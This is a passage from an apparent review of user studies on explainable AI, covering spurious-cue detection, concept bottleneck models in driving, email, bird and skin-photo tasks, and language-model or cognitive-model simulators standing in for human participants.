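In practice, people often don't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using three spurious cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Spurious cues predict the label in the training data but have no real connection with it. A model counted as relying on a cue if adding the cue to images of other classes made the model choose the associated class more than 85% of the time.

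One of their models estimated the age of a child's bones from a hand x-ray and relied on the hospital tag. When the researchers tested "tag" as a concept, TCAV revealed this reliance. When they tested only the anatomical concepts a radiologist would use, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores did not differ significantly from those of a normal model. TCAV measures each concept separately, so someone who never thinks to test the tag gets no warning. TCAV also missed the blurred background even when they tested for it.

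Attribution maps don't require anyone to name the cue, but someone has to look at an image that contains it. The maps also produced false alarms. The researchers scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For dog photos with a tag, the plain gradient map scored 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't, so a bright patch over the tag was no evidence that this model used it.

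They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The task came from *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), in which participants acted as quality testers for a company selling such classifiers. Only some participants were told about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median answers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

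| Explanation | Not told, normal model | Not told, biased model | Told, normal model | Told, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (attribution map) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who saw TCAV scores and knew about the possible cues tended to reject the biased model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for people who hadn't been told about the cues. That may be slightly too strong, since these people's median rating of the biased model was 3 with every kind of explanation and 4 without one. But 3 is the middle of the scale, which is hardly a rejection. A one-point difference may also mean little here, because people who knew about the cues but saw no explanation gave the biased model a higher median rating than the normal one.

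Asking people whether they would recommend a model may undercount those who noticed which features it relies on. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some participants in the dog-breed study may also have noticed the cue and recommended the model anyway.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS) (2022)* suggests in its subtitle that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all, and proposes a way to score explanation methods on this ability. Even if an explanation contains a sign of the cue, a person still has to notice it.

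### Finding concepts that nobody thought of

A list of concepts chosen in advance thus works well for checking whether a model relies on a suspected cue, but poorly for finding one that nobody suspects. Methods that discover concepts automatically could help find such cues, and CRAFT did help people learn to predict the outputs of a classifier that relied on snow. Achtibat and colleagues used their own method to find that a standard network was using watermarks to recognise safes, and that a filter that responded to the watermarks also contributed to other classes, including whistles, mops and can openers. When they switched off the filters that responded to the watermark, they found that the watermark helped the network recognise the safe but wasn't decisive.

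These successes depend on the method isolating the cue. ACE, for instance, can find only what its image segments separate. The several segmentation procedures that Adebayo and colleagues tried isolated the hospital tag in 25% of images and were ineffective for the stripes and the blur. The viewer's expertise may matter too, since a watermark expert might recognise a concept that looks like random white strokes to most people.

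Recent studies have mostly given people easier tasks than discovering an unknown bias. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining (2025)*, participants marked concepts that a model shouldn't use, but the researchers had added potentially spurious concepts to the list and explained the problem with the example of wolves and snow. *DEXTER (2025)* generates images of the features a classifier responds to. For "dog sled", none of the five most important features included a sled. Its 100 participants judged how well such images matched what the classifier attended to.

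### Seeing the cue and not minding

Even a visible cue helps only if people understand that the model shouldn't use it. Müller and Klausing showed 59 people photos of trespassers near railway tracks, along with a simulated AI's verdict on whether each situation was dangerous. Five other images served as the explanation, and any feature they all shared with the original photo was supposed to be one the AI had used.

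Participants rated the AI from 0 to 100. They gave it 60.1 when the images kept the person at the same distance from the tracks and 48.5 when the distance varied, which makes sense because distance affects the danger. A repeated background should have lowered the rating, since it suggested that the AI relied on scenery, but the AI scored 55.0 with a repeated background and 53.6 with varied ones, a difference that was not significant. Of the 59 participants, 40 were roughly indifferent, 14 preferred the repeated background and 5 preferred variety.

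The instructions had warned participants that explanation images can be too similar, which raises doubts about whether the AI would cope with other images. When the distance varied, participants even gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) had found a similar preference for close matches among 33 people. They rated an AI no higher when its explanation images showed various actions than when all of them showed the same wrong action, although variety could mean that the AI had learned to ignore an unimportant detail.

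Müller and Klausing suspect that people answered an easier question than the intended one. They may have asked whether the background matters to danger, rather than whether the AI used it, and ignored the background after deciding that it doesn't matter. The ratings can't confirm this, because nobody asked participants which features they thought the AI had used. The participants were also novices, and a railway safety expert might have been more critical. But if Müller and Klausing are right, naming the cue won't be enough, and an explanation may also have to say that a model that relies on scenery could fail at another stretch of track.

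## User studies of models whose decisions pass through concepts

Most explanations in the earlier experiments came from outside the model and could misdescribe it. People who use a concept bottleneck model see a step of the model's own computation, and they can often change a concept value.

Showing people the concepts behind a model's decision could help them predict its output or make better decisions of their own. It could also make them agree with the model more often, which is an improvement only when the model is right. Someone who agrees with every output of a model that is right 80% of the time will also be right 80% of the time, even without understanding how the model works.

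### A self-driving car that displays concepts

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) adds concepts to a self-driving car's planner, the network that chooses the car's path. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional published it in *Nature* in September 2026. CW-Net sits in the middle of the planner, where it converts the planner's internal values into concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". The planner's last stage uses those concepts to choose a path, and a display shows them to the driver.

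According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million driving scenes with labelled concepts and designed it to copy the original planner's decisions. Tomov (2026), who works at Motional and helped lead the research, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that CW-Net's driving performance was within 1% of that of leading algorithms. Tomov calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the concepts determine the path.

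That guarantee applies only to the planner with CW-Net installed, and two planners can drive equally well on average but choose different paths in a particular scene. It also covers only the numbers, not their names. The value called "close to cyclist" affects the path, but it may be high when there is no cyclist nearby. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that CW-Net misclassified some concepts in validation tests.

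In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed that the cone was the reason. The researchers removed the cone, but the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. Removing the cone disproved the driver's theory without an explanation from CW-Net, but the display was useful because it suggested what to investigate next.

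According to the Czech news site Centrum.cz, the car also stopped repeatedly near a passenger pick-up zone. This time the display showed a raised value for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car relative to some parked cars, the value fell and the car drove on. This is better evidence for the explanation, because the driver changed what the concept named and the car responded as expected. But moving the car also changed its view of everything else.

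The most serious case involved a cyclist. The car stopped safely every time, so the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account, but the cyclist concept stayed close to zero. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner wasn't set up to receive information about cyclists. It chose a path that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency system braked. The driver became more cautious after seeing the display, before the researchers had found the cause.

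A low value alone could not have proved this, because CW-Net was relatively poor at detecting bicycles and the fault might have been in CW-Net rather than the original planner. The missing input probably explains the poor detection too, since CW-Net's only input is what reaches the planner.

### Predicting what the car will do

These episodes involved very few people, so the researchers also ran online experiments with recorded driving scenes. According to The Rundown, one experiment had nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another had 99 people and compared concepts with information about the car's speed and steering. That is a good comparison because any extra information on a screen might make people pay more attention.

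MIT News reports that the concepts significantly improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour. Centrum.cz reports that the benefit was greatest when the car did something people would not have expected. This is plausible because people can already predict routine behaviour, such as stopping at a red light.

None of these accounts gives the size of the improvement or the number of concepts on the display. The results therefore support the claim that concepts can help people predict what a planner will do, but not any claim about how many concepts a driver can follow. Nine experts are too few to show whether experts benefit more or less than other people. The team recorded the scenes for the experiment with 99 people while a human was driving, and the accounts don't explain how the team worked out what the planner would have done.

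Drivers on the test track needed time to interpret the displayed probabilities, and a driver has to do this while watching the road. The researchers call CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in a few scenarios with one type of planner. Nobody has shown that it prevents crashes. Several of the researchers work for Motional, and there is a patent application for the technology.

### Six concepts for emails and sparrows

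In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested whether concepts help people decide correctly. They had 363 people classify emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 people classify photos of birds as Le Conte's sparrows or Savannah sparrows.

Each model used six concepts, three for each answer. "Problem alert", "time pressure" and "attachment interaction" pointed to a fraudulent email, while "update notification", "operational tone" and "reply request" pointed to a legitimate one. The bird concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat". The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four levels of support:

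- no support
- the model's label
- the label and the six concepts, shown as blue boxes if the model had detected them and grey boxes if it had not
- the same display, but with boxes that people could click to change a concept and see whether the label changed

Each participant classified ten items without feedback. The model was right about eight of the ten, so a participant who always followed it would score 80%.

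| Support | People (emails) | Accuracy (emails) | People (birds) | Accuracy (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 76% | 85 | 73% |
| Label only | 95 | 81% | 85 | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 92 | 83% | 86 | 82% |
| Label and changeable concepts | 87 | 83% | 86 | 83% |

With emails, people did significantly better with every kind of support than with none. With birds, they did significantly better with fixed or changeable concepts, but not with the label alone. People with concepts didn't do significantly better than people with only the label in either task, so the study doesn't show that concepts helped more than the label.

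The largest such difference for birds was 4 points, between the label alone and changeable concepts, and no difference for emails was larger. A rough 95% confidence interval, estimated from the published odds ratio, runs from 1 point in favour of the label alone to 8 points in favour of the concepts, so the concepts may have helped quite a lot or not at all. The label accounts for most of the measured gain over no support, 5 of the 7 points for emails and 6 of the 10 for birds.

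Even the best groups scored only 3 points above the 80% they could have reached by always following the model. To score above 80%, people have to notice when the model is wrong. In the email task, people who saw fixed concepts were right about 68% of the items the model got wrong, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047). People who saw changeable concepts fell in between and were not significantly better than the label-only group.

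With birds, this advantage disappeared. When the model was wrong, people were right about 70% of the time without support, 55% with the label and 50% with fixed concepts, judging by the published averages. The published figure for changeable concepts is 60%. None of the differences between these groups was significant, and nothing suggests that fixed concepts helped people catch the model's mistakes. Their benefit came from the photos that the model got right, where people's accuracy was 90%, compared with 74% without support.

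### What else the concept groups received

The instructions gave the concept groups information that the other groups didn't get. Everyone in the bird study saw three example photos of each species. People in the concept groups also read a list of the six features, with a definition of each, a picture showing where to look and the species it suggested. Like a bird guide, this list could have improved their accuracy even if they ignored the model. The email instructions similarly listed three signs of fraud and three signs of a legitimate message. The study had no group that saw only the list, so it can't separate the value of the list from the value of knowing what the model had detected.

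Some of the bird concepts also had misleading names. The model learned to detect "brown crown", "buff nape" and "solid belly" from the dataset's labels, but participants were shown the names "crested head", "warm-coloured eyebrow" and "plain sides". A crest is a tuft of feathers, not a colour, and the nape is at the back of the neck, though the researchers describe the new names as slight revisions for clarity. Someone who saw a tuft and switched on "crested head" changed the model's value for a brown crown. Both count towards the Savannah sparrow, so the change could help a person name the bird while giving them a wrong idea of what the model detects.

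The researchers also made the email task artificial by removing sender addresses and real names. They did this because an odd address can reveal fraud without the concepts. People who can see the address might do much better on their own, so a model might help them less.

In the bird study, 130 people with no support failed an attention check, compared with 38 who had only the label, 19 who had fixed concepts and 9 who had changeable ones. Bogani and colleagues suspect that people without support overlooked the instructions in the checks because they weren't used to seeing text on the screen. Those in that group who passed may have been unusually attentive, which would make the model's benefit look smaller than it was. To fill the groups, the researchers stopped assigning people at random after the first 400, but the results were the same when they analysed only those 400.

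The concepts had little effect on overall trust in the model, which did not differ significantly between the groups with support in either study. In the bird study, people who could change the concepts were more confident in their answers than people without support, with medians of 4 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 6.

### Who changed the concepts, and when

People used the boxes to change wrongly detected concepts more often than correctly detected ones, but they left most of the wrong ones unchanged. They changed 22% of the email concepts that the model had detected wrongly and 9% of those it had detected correctly. For birds, the figures were 33% and 5%.

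One reason is that 31 of 87 people in the email study and 30 of 86 in the bird study never changed a concept. Among those who changed at least one, the rates for wrong concepts rise to about 34% for emails and 51% for birds. Whether a concept is wrong is also less certain for emails. Two of the researchers labelled the study's items independently and agreed on 90% of the bird concepts but only 74% of the email concepts.

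With emails, people were right about equally often whether or not they had changed a concept (82% and 83%). With birds, they were right 88% of the time when they had changed one and 79% when they had not. Bogani and colleagues suggest that changing concepts helps when the task is unfamiliar and the concepts are clear.

A simpler explanation is that correcting concepts could improve the bird model's labels much more than the email model's. When the researchers gave the second half of the bird model the correct concept values, it named all 59 test birds correctly. With the values the model had detected, its accuracy was 81.4%. Its wrong labels therefore came from wrongly detected concepts, which a user could correct. For emails, accuracy was 93% with the correct concept values and 92.3% with the detected ones, so even a user who corrected every concept would have raised accuracy by less than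 one percentage point on average.

When concepts are fixed, visible errors in them may also lead people to reject correct labels, a drawback that changeable concepts may avoid. In an exploratory analysis of birds that the model had labelled correctly, each visible concept error multiplied the odds that people accepted the label by 0.72 if the concepts were fixed and by 1.21 if they were changeable (the second figure is from the table; it is 1.12 in the text). The difference between the two was barely significant (p = 0.042), and neither effect was significant by itself. The drawback is plausible, though, since someone who sees "striped chest" on a bird with a plain chest has a good reason to doubt the rest of the model's output.

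### The 86% result

Bogani and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the 30 people who had never changed a bird concept. The remaining 56 averaged 86% accuracy, significantly higher than the 79% averaged by people who saw only the label (p = 0.049). This is the study's only evidence that a concept bottleneck model gives better overall accuracy than the label alone.

The comparison is unfair because it removes the less active people from only one group. Some people in the label-only group would also have ignored the boxes if given them, but nobody knows which ones. If people who ignore the boxes also look less carefully at the birds, removing them raises the group's average even if changing concepts is useless.

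The averages suggest this may have happened. All 86 people averaged 83% and 56 of them averaged 86%, so the other 30 must have averaged about 77%. Those 30 saw the same information as the people with fixed concepts, who averaged 82%. With only 30 people, the gap could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if those 30 were less careful.

The researchers acknowledge this problem but doubt that it explains the whole result, because the same exclusion didn't produce a comparable improvement with emails. Their tables weaken that argument. Compared with no support, changeable concepts multiplied the odds of a correct email classification by 1.65 before the exclusion and 2.04 after it. For birds, the figure rose from 1.98 to 2.69. On a logarithmic scale, the increase for emails was about 70% as large as that for birds.

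A fairer estimate compares everyone by the group to which they were assigned. Making the concepts changeable raised accuracy on birds from 82% to 83%. If this affected only the 65% of people who used the option, their accuracy rose by about 1 / 0.65 = 1.5 points, with a margin of error of roughly 7 or 8 points. For emails, the estimate is about zero. The study therefore can't rule out a useful effect of interventions, but 86% probably overstates what they achieve.

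### Skin photos and Blackjack

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested interventions with experts as well as laypeople. The experts were 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each classified ten photos as malignant melanoma, a skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model estimated 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and the clinicians could change each estimate with a slider. Half of them also saw attribution maps.

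The clinicians were right on 78.3% of the photos and the model on 70%. Because every clinician worked with the model, the study can't show whether the model helped them. Clinicians who made interventions averaged practically the same as those who didn't (78.6% and 78.0%). Those with attribution maps averaged 81.7% and those without 75.0%, but with six people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance.

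The researchers treated agreement with the model as a sign of trust. Clinicians agreed with the model's first diagnosis on 77.5% of the photos. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, they would have agreed on only about 61%:

0.783 × 0.70 + 0.217 × 0.30 = 0.61

The higher figure could mean that the clinicians followed the model, but the same photos may have been easy or difficult for both. Only a comparison with clinicians who hadn't seen the model's diagnosis could distinguish these explanations.

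Clinicians agreed with the model's diagnosis on 65.6% of the 32 photos where they intervened and 81.8% of the other 88. Furby and colleagues conclude that clinicians trusted the model too much when they didn't intervene. But they may have intervened because they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

The paper also reports that clinicians' agreement with the model rose from 65.6% to 78.1% after interventions. The higher figure counts any answer that matched a diagnosis the model gave while the clinician was moving the sliders. There were only two possible diagnoses, so if the model's output changed even once, either answer counted as agreement. Agreement with the model's final diagnosis was 65.6%, the same as before the interventions.

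In the second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. The concepts described features of the cards, such as the total value of the player's hand. The researchers used an accurate model and a less accurate one, which was trained on cards with different designs for the aces and sevens. They paired each model with each of four kinds of display, making eight groups of 13 people. A correct answer was the best move according to a published strategy, whether or not it won the game.

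| Display | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| With concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| With concepts and sliders, sliders not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| With concepts and sliders, sliders used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| With concepts, sliders and attribution maps, sliders not used | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| With concepts, sliders and attribution maps, sliders used | 83.4% | 86.6% |

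People who saw concepts without sliders chose the correct move more often than people who saw only the suggestion (p = 0.042). With the accurate model, people who saw the same concepts with sliders did about as well as people without concepts, although they should have improved too if the concepts had caused the difference. The sliders may have distracted them, or the 91.0% for the small group without sliders may have been luck.

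Interventions didn't significantly improve accuracy. The published overall averages are 83.3% for people who intervened using the sliders and 84.7% for those who didn't, but the two figures are probably swapped. All four groups who used the sliders averaged more than 83.3%, so their combined average can't be 83.3%.

Players made the right move 74.4% of the time in their first game, when they had no model, and 83.6% of the time afterwards. Some of this improvement may come from practice.

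The paper also uses the wrong accuracy figures when it discusses trust. It compares how often players agreed with the two models to accuracies of 99.8% and 96.4%, but these are the shares of concept values that the models got right. Their accuracy in choosing moves was 98.9% and 81.3%. The mistake matters most for the less accurate model. Players agreed with it on 74.6% of moves, which is about 22 points below its concept accuracy but only about 7 points below its move accuracy, so they were much less sceptical of it than the paper's comparison suggests.

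### Small groups and one-tailed tests

With 13 people in each Blackjack group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 11 points or more. The figures for interventions depend on even fewer people. Of the 52 players with sliders, 23 used them, on 60 moves in total. Seven of the 12 clinicians used them, and two of those seven made almost 60 of the 93 changes.

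Furby and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction and halve the p-value when the difference goes that way. Five of their results were significant, with p-values between 0.03 and 0.042. Two-tailed tests would have given values between 0.06 and 0.084, so none of the five would have been significant, even without a correction for the number of tests.

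A one-tailed test can be reasonable if researchers have a good reason to expect one direction before they see the data. Here, the researchers tested for lower agreement when clinicians intervened, but for higher agreement when Blackjack players did. The Blackjack result also seems to depend on counting agreement with any of the model's suggestions, which gives 86.7% for moves with interventions and 77.1% for moves without them. Agreement with the final suggestion was 83.3%, only about 1.1 standard errors above 77.1%.

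The study is more informative about how people use sliders. Koh and colleagues had tested interventions by having software replace wrong concept values with the labelled ones, but people often changed values for other reasons. In the Blackjack experiment, only 83 of 243 changes looked like corrections, in which a player moved a concept once, to a value close to 0 or 1. The others looked more like experiments to see how the model would respond, and players reversed 60 of their changes. Clinicians made the two kinds of change almost equally often.

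Human interventions often made the concept values more accurate but mostly failed to improve the model's output. The exception was the less accurate Blackjack model, which had more mistakes to correct. Furby and colleagues suggest that people and models use concepts differently. Leakage, the hidden information in concept values, could also explain the lack of improvement. People also made many of the changes as experiments, so a worse output doesn't show that genuine corrections do harm.

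### What the studies imply about the number of concepts

None of these studies varied the number of concepts within a task. The sparrow model had six concepts and the skin model had 22, but the two studies also differed in their participants, images, models and controls. Comparing their results therefore can't show whether six concepts work better than 22.

Both studies instead followed the advice to keep lists short, which came from the experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues. Bogani and colleagues chose six concepts to reduce mental effort, and Furby and colleagues used a scrollable list so that people would see fewer concepts at once. These choices are reasonable, but good results with a short list are not evidence that a longer one would have done worse.

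For emails, people effectively had fewer than six concepts to consider, because the boxes for two of them would seldom have been blue. Both concepts were rare, and the model detected "attachment interaction" in only 7% of the test emails that contained it and "reply request" in 24%.

A longer list also gives users more chances to change a concept that was already right. In the bird study, people changed 33% of wrong concepts and 5% of right ones. Suppose these rates stayed the same for a photo with 22 concepts, two of them wrong. The average user would correct 0.33 × 2 = 0.7 wrong concepts but change 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 right ones. With six concepts, one of them wrong, the figures would be 0.33 and 0.25. The real rates would probably depend on the length of the list, and people may undo some of their changes. But if a model detects most of its concepts correctly, users can introduce more errors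 than they fix, even if they are much more likely to change a wrong concept than a right one.

Six concepts were enough for the sparrows partly because there were only two species to tell apart. Many of the bird dataset's 112 concepts have the same value for both. A model that has to distinguish 200 species needs many of those concepts, and nobody has tested whether people can usefully check and correct them all.

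## Using language models and cognitive models in place of human participants

Each new concept count or explanation method in an experiment needs another group of people. Comparing five ways of finding concepts at seven list lengths takes 35 groups. Detecting a five-point difference in the ticking experiment takes roughly 500 people per group, so the full comparison would need 17,500 participants. At that experiment's cost of $6.40 per person, this would cost about $112,000 for a single classifier. Specialists are even harder to recruit, and *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) suggests getting early feedback from language models before asking clinicians for their time.

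Researchers have tried replacing human participants with general-purpose language models, which answer the questions a participant would answer. They have also tried cognitive models, which are programs built to remember and reason as people do, including making the same kinds of mistakes.

### How ConSim tests concepts on a language model

*ConSim* explains text classifiers to a language model, called the simulator, and measures how well the simulator then predicts their outputs. One of the classifiers assigns short biographies to ten occupations. The test has three phases:

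1. The simulator receives a description of the task and usually a list of concepts, with their importance for each class. A concept appears as the five words that activate it most. For example, "surgeon, neurosurgery, surgery, surgeons, surgical" counts towards the class "surgeon".
2. It receives 20 biographies with the classifier's outputs. Some versions add the concepts that contributed to each output.
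3. It receives 20 new biographies without explanations, which could give the answers away, and has to predict the classifier's outputs.

The score is the share of the new texts for which the simulator correctly predicts the classifier's output. The researchers chose the 40 texts so that the classifier was wrong about half of them. The baseline is the same test without concepts.

Some concepts contain information the simulator couldn't easily guess. "Dentist" has one concept made up of dental words and another that includes "Patel", "Bangalore" and "Delhi", so the classifier apparently associates Indian names and places with dentists.

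The researchers compared five methods of extracting concepts: non-negative matrix factorisation (which CRAFT also uses), sparse autoencoders, independent component analysis (ICA), principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD). They also tried treating each of the network's internal values as a concept. The texts were biographies, two sets of film reviews and a set of emotional tweets. Combining the methods and texts with five classifiers and several versions of the prompt gave 24,560 settings (23,360 according to the appendix). Running them all on GPT-4o-mini cost about $7.

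Scores from different datasets aren't comparable, so the researchers compared the methods in pairs under identical settings and ranked each by how many other methods it beat. Matrix factorisation came first, and sparse autoencoders and ICA tied for second. Raw internal values came fourth, no explanation fifth, PCA sixth and SVD last. The simulator therefore tended to do worse with concepts from PCA or SVD than with no explanation.

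The number of extracted concepts ranged from 3 to 500, but the prompt included only those that made up more than 5% of the total importance for at least one class. Since the shares for a class add up to 100%, fewer than 20 concepts can pass this threshold for any one class. In the biography example, the prompt included 15 of 20 concepts, with one to three for each class. The researchers used separate texts to choose the best number of extracted concepts for each method and dataset, and reported results only for that number. It was often very high, but this is little evidence of how many concepts a simulator can use, let alone a person.

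### The missing check against people

No people took the test. Matrix factorisation also ranked first with two other simulators, both versions of Google's Gemini 1.5, but that shows only that the language models gave the same top result. The researchers acknowledge there is no proof that people would produce the same ranking.

They rely instead on a study in which Bombassei De Bona and colleagues had seven language models repeat an earlier experiment on people. Participants read explanations of an app's decisions about drink-driving limits or chemical safety, which described either the causes of the outcome or what would have changed it. They rated how helpful the explanations were and predicted the app's output for new cases. The language models reproduced most of the original conclusions, though the results varied with the model and with whether it had access to its own earlier answers.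 Agreement about these two kinds of explanation doesn't show that language models would rank methods of finding concepts as people do.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people and language models to predict a model's answer to an altered question, with or without the model's explanation of its original answer. The explanations improved both groups' predictions, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the predictor. A weaker language model gained 30 to 32 percentage points on average and a stronger one 15 to 16, because the stronger one predicted more answers correctly without explanations.

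Part of the weaker model's gain may have come from answering more often when given explanations, rather than from understanding better. Simulators could decline to answer, and on one type of yes-or-no question the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation, below the 50% expected from guessing.

### How a simulator can bypass the explanation

In *ConSim*, explanations made no detectable difference to GPT-4o-mini's scores when the real class names were used. The researchers suspected that the model was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, a September 2026 replication led by the same first author, examined this problem more closely.

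The replication used a newer simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B, and six datasets, and found broadly the same ranking. Sparse autoencoders came first, ahead of ICA and a variant of matrix factorisation, and PCA and SVD were again near the bottom. But the differences were small when the class names were visible. Concepts generally raised the score by one to three points for Qwen and two of the three other simulators, but tended to lower it for the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B.

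The simulators could do well with almost no information about the classifier. Given only the task and the class names, they scored above 70% on several datasets. A simulator that labelled every text correctly would score just 50%, because the classifier was wrong about half of them. To reach 70%, it has to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's errors:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%

The researchers don't establish how it does this. One likely reason is that an ambiguous biography misleads both models in the same way. A high score can therefore come from a similarity between two language models that an ordinary human participant wouldn't share.

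On one set of film reviews, the simulators solved the original task instead of predicting the classifier's outputs. With only the class names, their answers matched the reviews' true labels more than 90% of the time but the classifier's outputs only about half the time. Telling a simulator to reproduce another classifier's output, even when its own answer differed, generally lowered its scores.

Very different concepts could lead to the same score. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, the sparse autoencoder's main concept for "dentist" included "Dentistry" and "teeth". SVD's main concept consisted of academic words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", which counted against "dentist". The average score was 71.2% with either method. Explanations helped most with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, on which the simulators did worse without explanations.

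*ConSim* tried to force simulators to use the explanation by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0". The replication shows that this creates another shortcut. Its researchers added a deliberately empty explanation in which each concept is the name of a class, so the concept for "Class_0" is "surgeon". This explanation reveals what the label stands for but not how the classifier recognises surgeons.

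With real class names, the empty explanation scored only 0.2 points above no explanation. With hidden names, it ranked first, 13.8 points above no explanation and 2.2 points above the sparse autoencoder. The sparse autoencoder therefore scored 11.6 points above no explanation, a far larger gain than with real names. Much of that gain could have come from words like "teeth" revealing which class was "dentist".

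Experiments on people can have the same weakness. For example, a large weight for "bed" can let participants guess the hidden name of a scene. Adding a group that sees only the class names would show how much of the benefit comes from such guessing.

The researchers recommend including such a baseline, using several simulators, testing more of the classifier's errors, and choosing tasks that a simulator can't solve from prior knowledge. Their own simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason step by step, so larger models might use explanations better. But a larger model may also solve the original task better and so need an explanation less.

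*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also uses simulators' scores to estimate how useful explanation methods are to people. It trains a separate simulator for each method. Unlike the simulators in *ConSim*, these also receive explanations for the test texts.

### A model of how people use explanations

In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's output from five attributes, such as a wine's alcohol content and acidity. They then ran an online experiment with 335 people, using data on wine, incomes and forests.

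One group saw no explanation. A second saw bars showing each attribute's importance, and a third saw signed bars that also showed which of two classes each attribute favoured. Everyone practised on ten cases with feedback and then predicted 18 outputs with the explanation in view and 18 without it, in each of two sessions. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The students' comments suggested several strategies, which the researchers turned into equations. Some students focused on the same few attributes each time and looked for similar cases in memory. Others compared cases using whichever attributes had the longest bars. A third strategy was adding up the evidence for each class. A few students looked only at the pattern of bars and ignored the attribute values, which is a mistake because importance alone doesn't show which class an attribute favours.

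In the strategies that rely on similar cases, each remembered case has a weight:

weight = e^(−αd) / √t

Here d is the difference between the remembered case and the new one, t is the time since the person saw it, and α sets how quickly the weight falls as the difference grows. Cases that are too old drop out of memory. If two equally similar cases belong to different classes and the person saw one of them four times as long ago, the older case counts half as much. The model chooses the class of the newer case with a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 67%.

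The table gives the average accuracy of people, followed by that of the virtual participants.

| Explanation | Incomes | Forests | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed bars, in view | 85.8% / 78.9% | 94.7% / 96.4% | 83.8% / 80.9% |
| Importance bars, in view | 80.1% / 77.4% | 61.7% / 64.6% | 65.4% / 65.8% |
| Signed bars, hidden | 79.7% / 73.4% | 56.6% / 56.2% | 66.7% / 68.2% |
| Importance bars, hidden | 73.7% / 69.3% | 58.6% / 57.5% | 69.1% / 68.8% |
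| None at any time | 68.4% / 60.5% | 58.0% / 55.8% | 61.3% / 64.8% |

In the forest results, people correctly predicted 94.7% of outputs with signed bars in view but only 56.6% without them, so they were mostly reading the answer off the bars. The paper reports that people who had practised with explanations did significantly better without them than people who had never seen any. But in its tables, only the comparison for importance bars and wine was significant, out of six. The groups that never saw an explanation had only about 16 people per dataset.

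Rawshan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.988 between the accuracies of people and virtual participants, but the 15 pairs in the table give about 0.95. Accuracies can also be highly correlated without being equal. For incomes, the virtual participants scored 3 to 8 points lower than people in every row, while for forests and wine the average gap was under 2 points.

The researchers also fitted the model's settings, and the share of people using each strategy, to answers from the same experiment, so some of the agreement comes from this fitting. On their measure of fit to individual answers, which penalises extra adjustable settings, the cognitive model scored slightly better than standard machine-learning models for people with no explanation or with importance bars. For people with signed bars, two of the standard models fitted better, although the paper's table marks the cognitive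 model as best.

### Memory, arithmetic and time

*Rules or Weights?*, by the same team, uses a more detailed model called CoXAM. It covers the experiment described earlier, in which hiding a decision tree lowered people's accuracy but hiding a list of weights made no significant difference.

CoXAM stores explanations in memory as small facts. Each fact has an activation:

activation = ln(Σ 1/√tⱼ) − m + noise

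The sum runs over every earlier use of the fact, tⱼ is the time since each use, and m counts mismatches with what the person is trying to recall. Recall fails if the activation is below a threshold. Frequent and recent use raises the activation, which makes the fact easier to remember.

A weight is a single fact, such as the number attached to alcohol. To follow a tree from memory, a person has to recall an attribute, a threshold and a branch at every step, then the label at the end, which makes seven facts for a tree with two levels. If each recall succeeded 95% of the time, all seven would succeed 0.95⁷ ≈ 70% of the time. Forgetting one step can stop the person from reaching the end of the tree, whereas forgetting a weight only removes one term from a sum.

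The model has two strategies for weights. One is rough mental arithmetic. The other is a general sense of how strongly each attribute counts for or against a class, which develops with feedback. The speed and accuracy of a decision depend on how far the contributions agree:

clarity = |sum of the contributions| / sum of their absolute sizes

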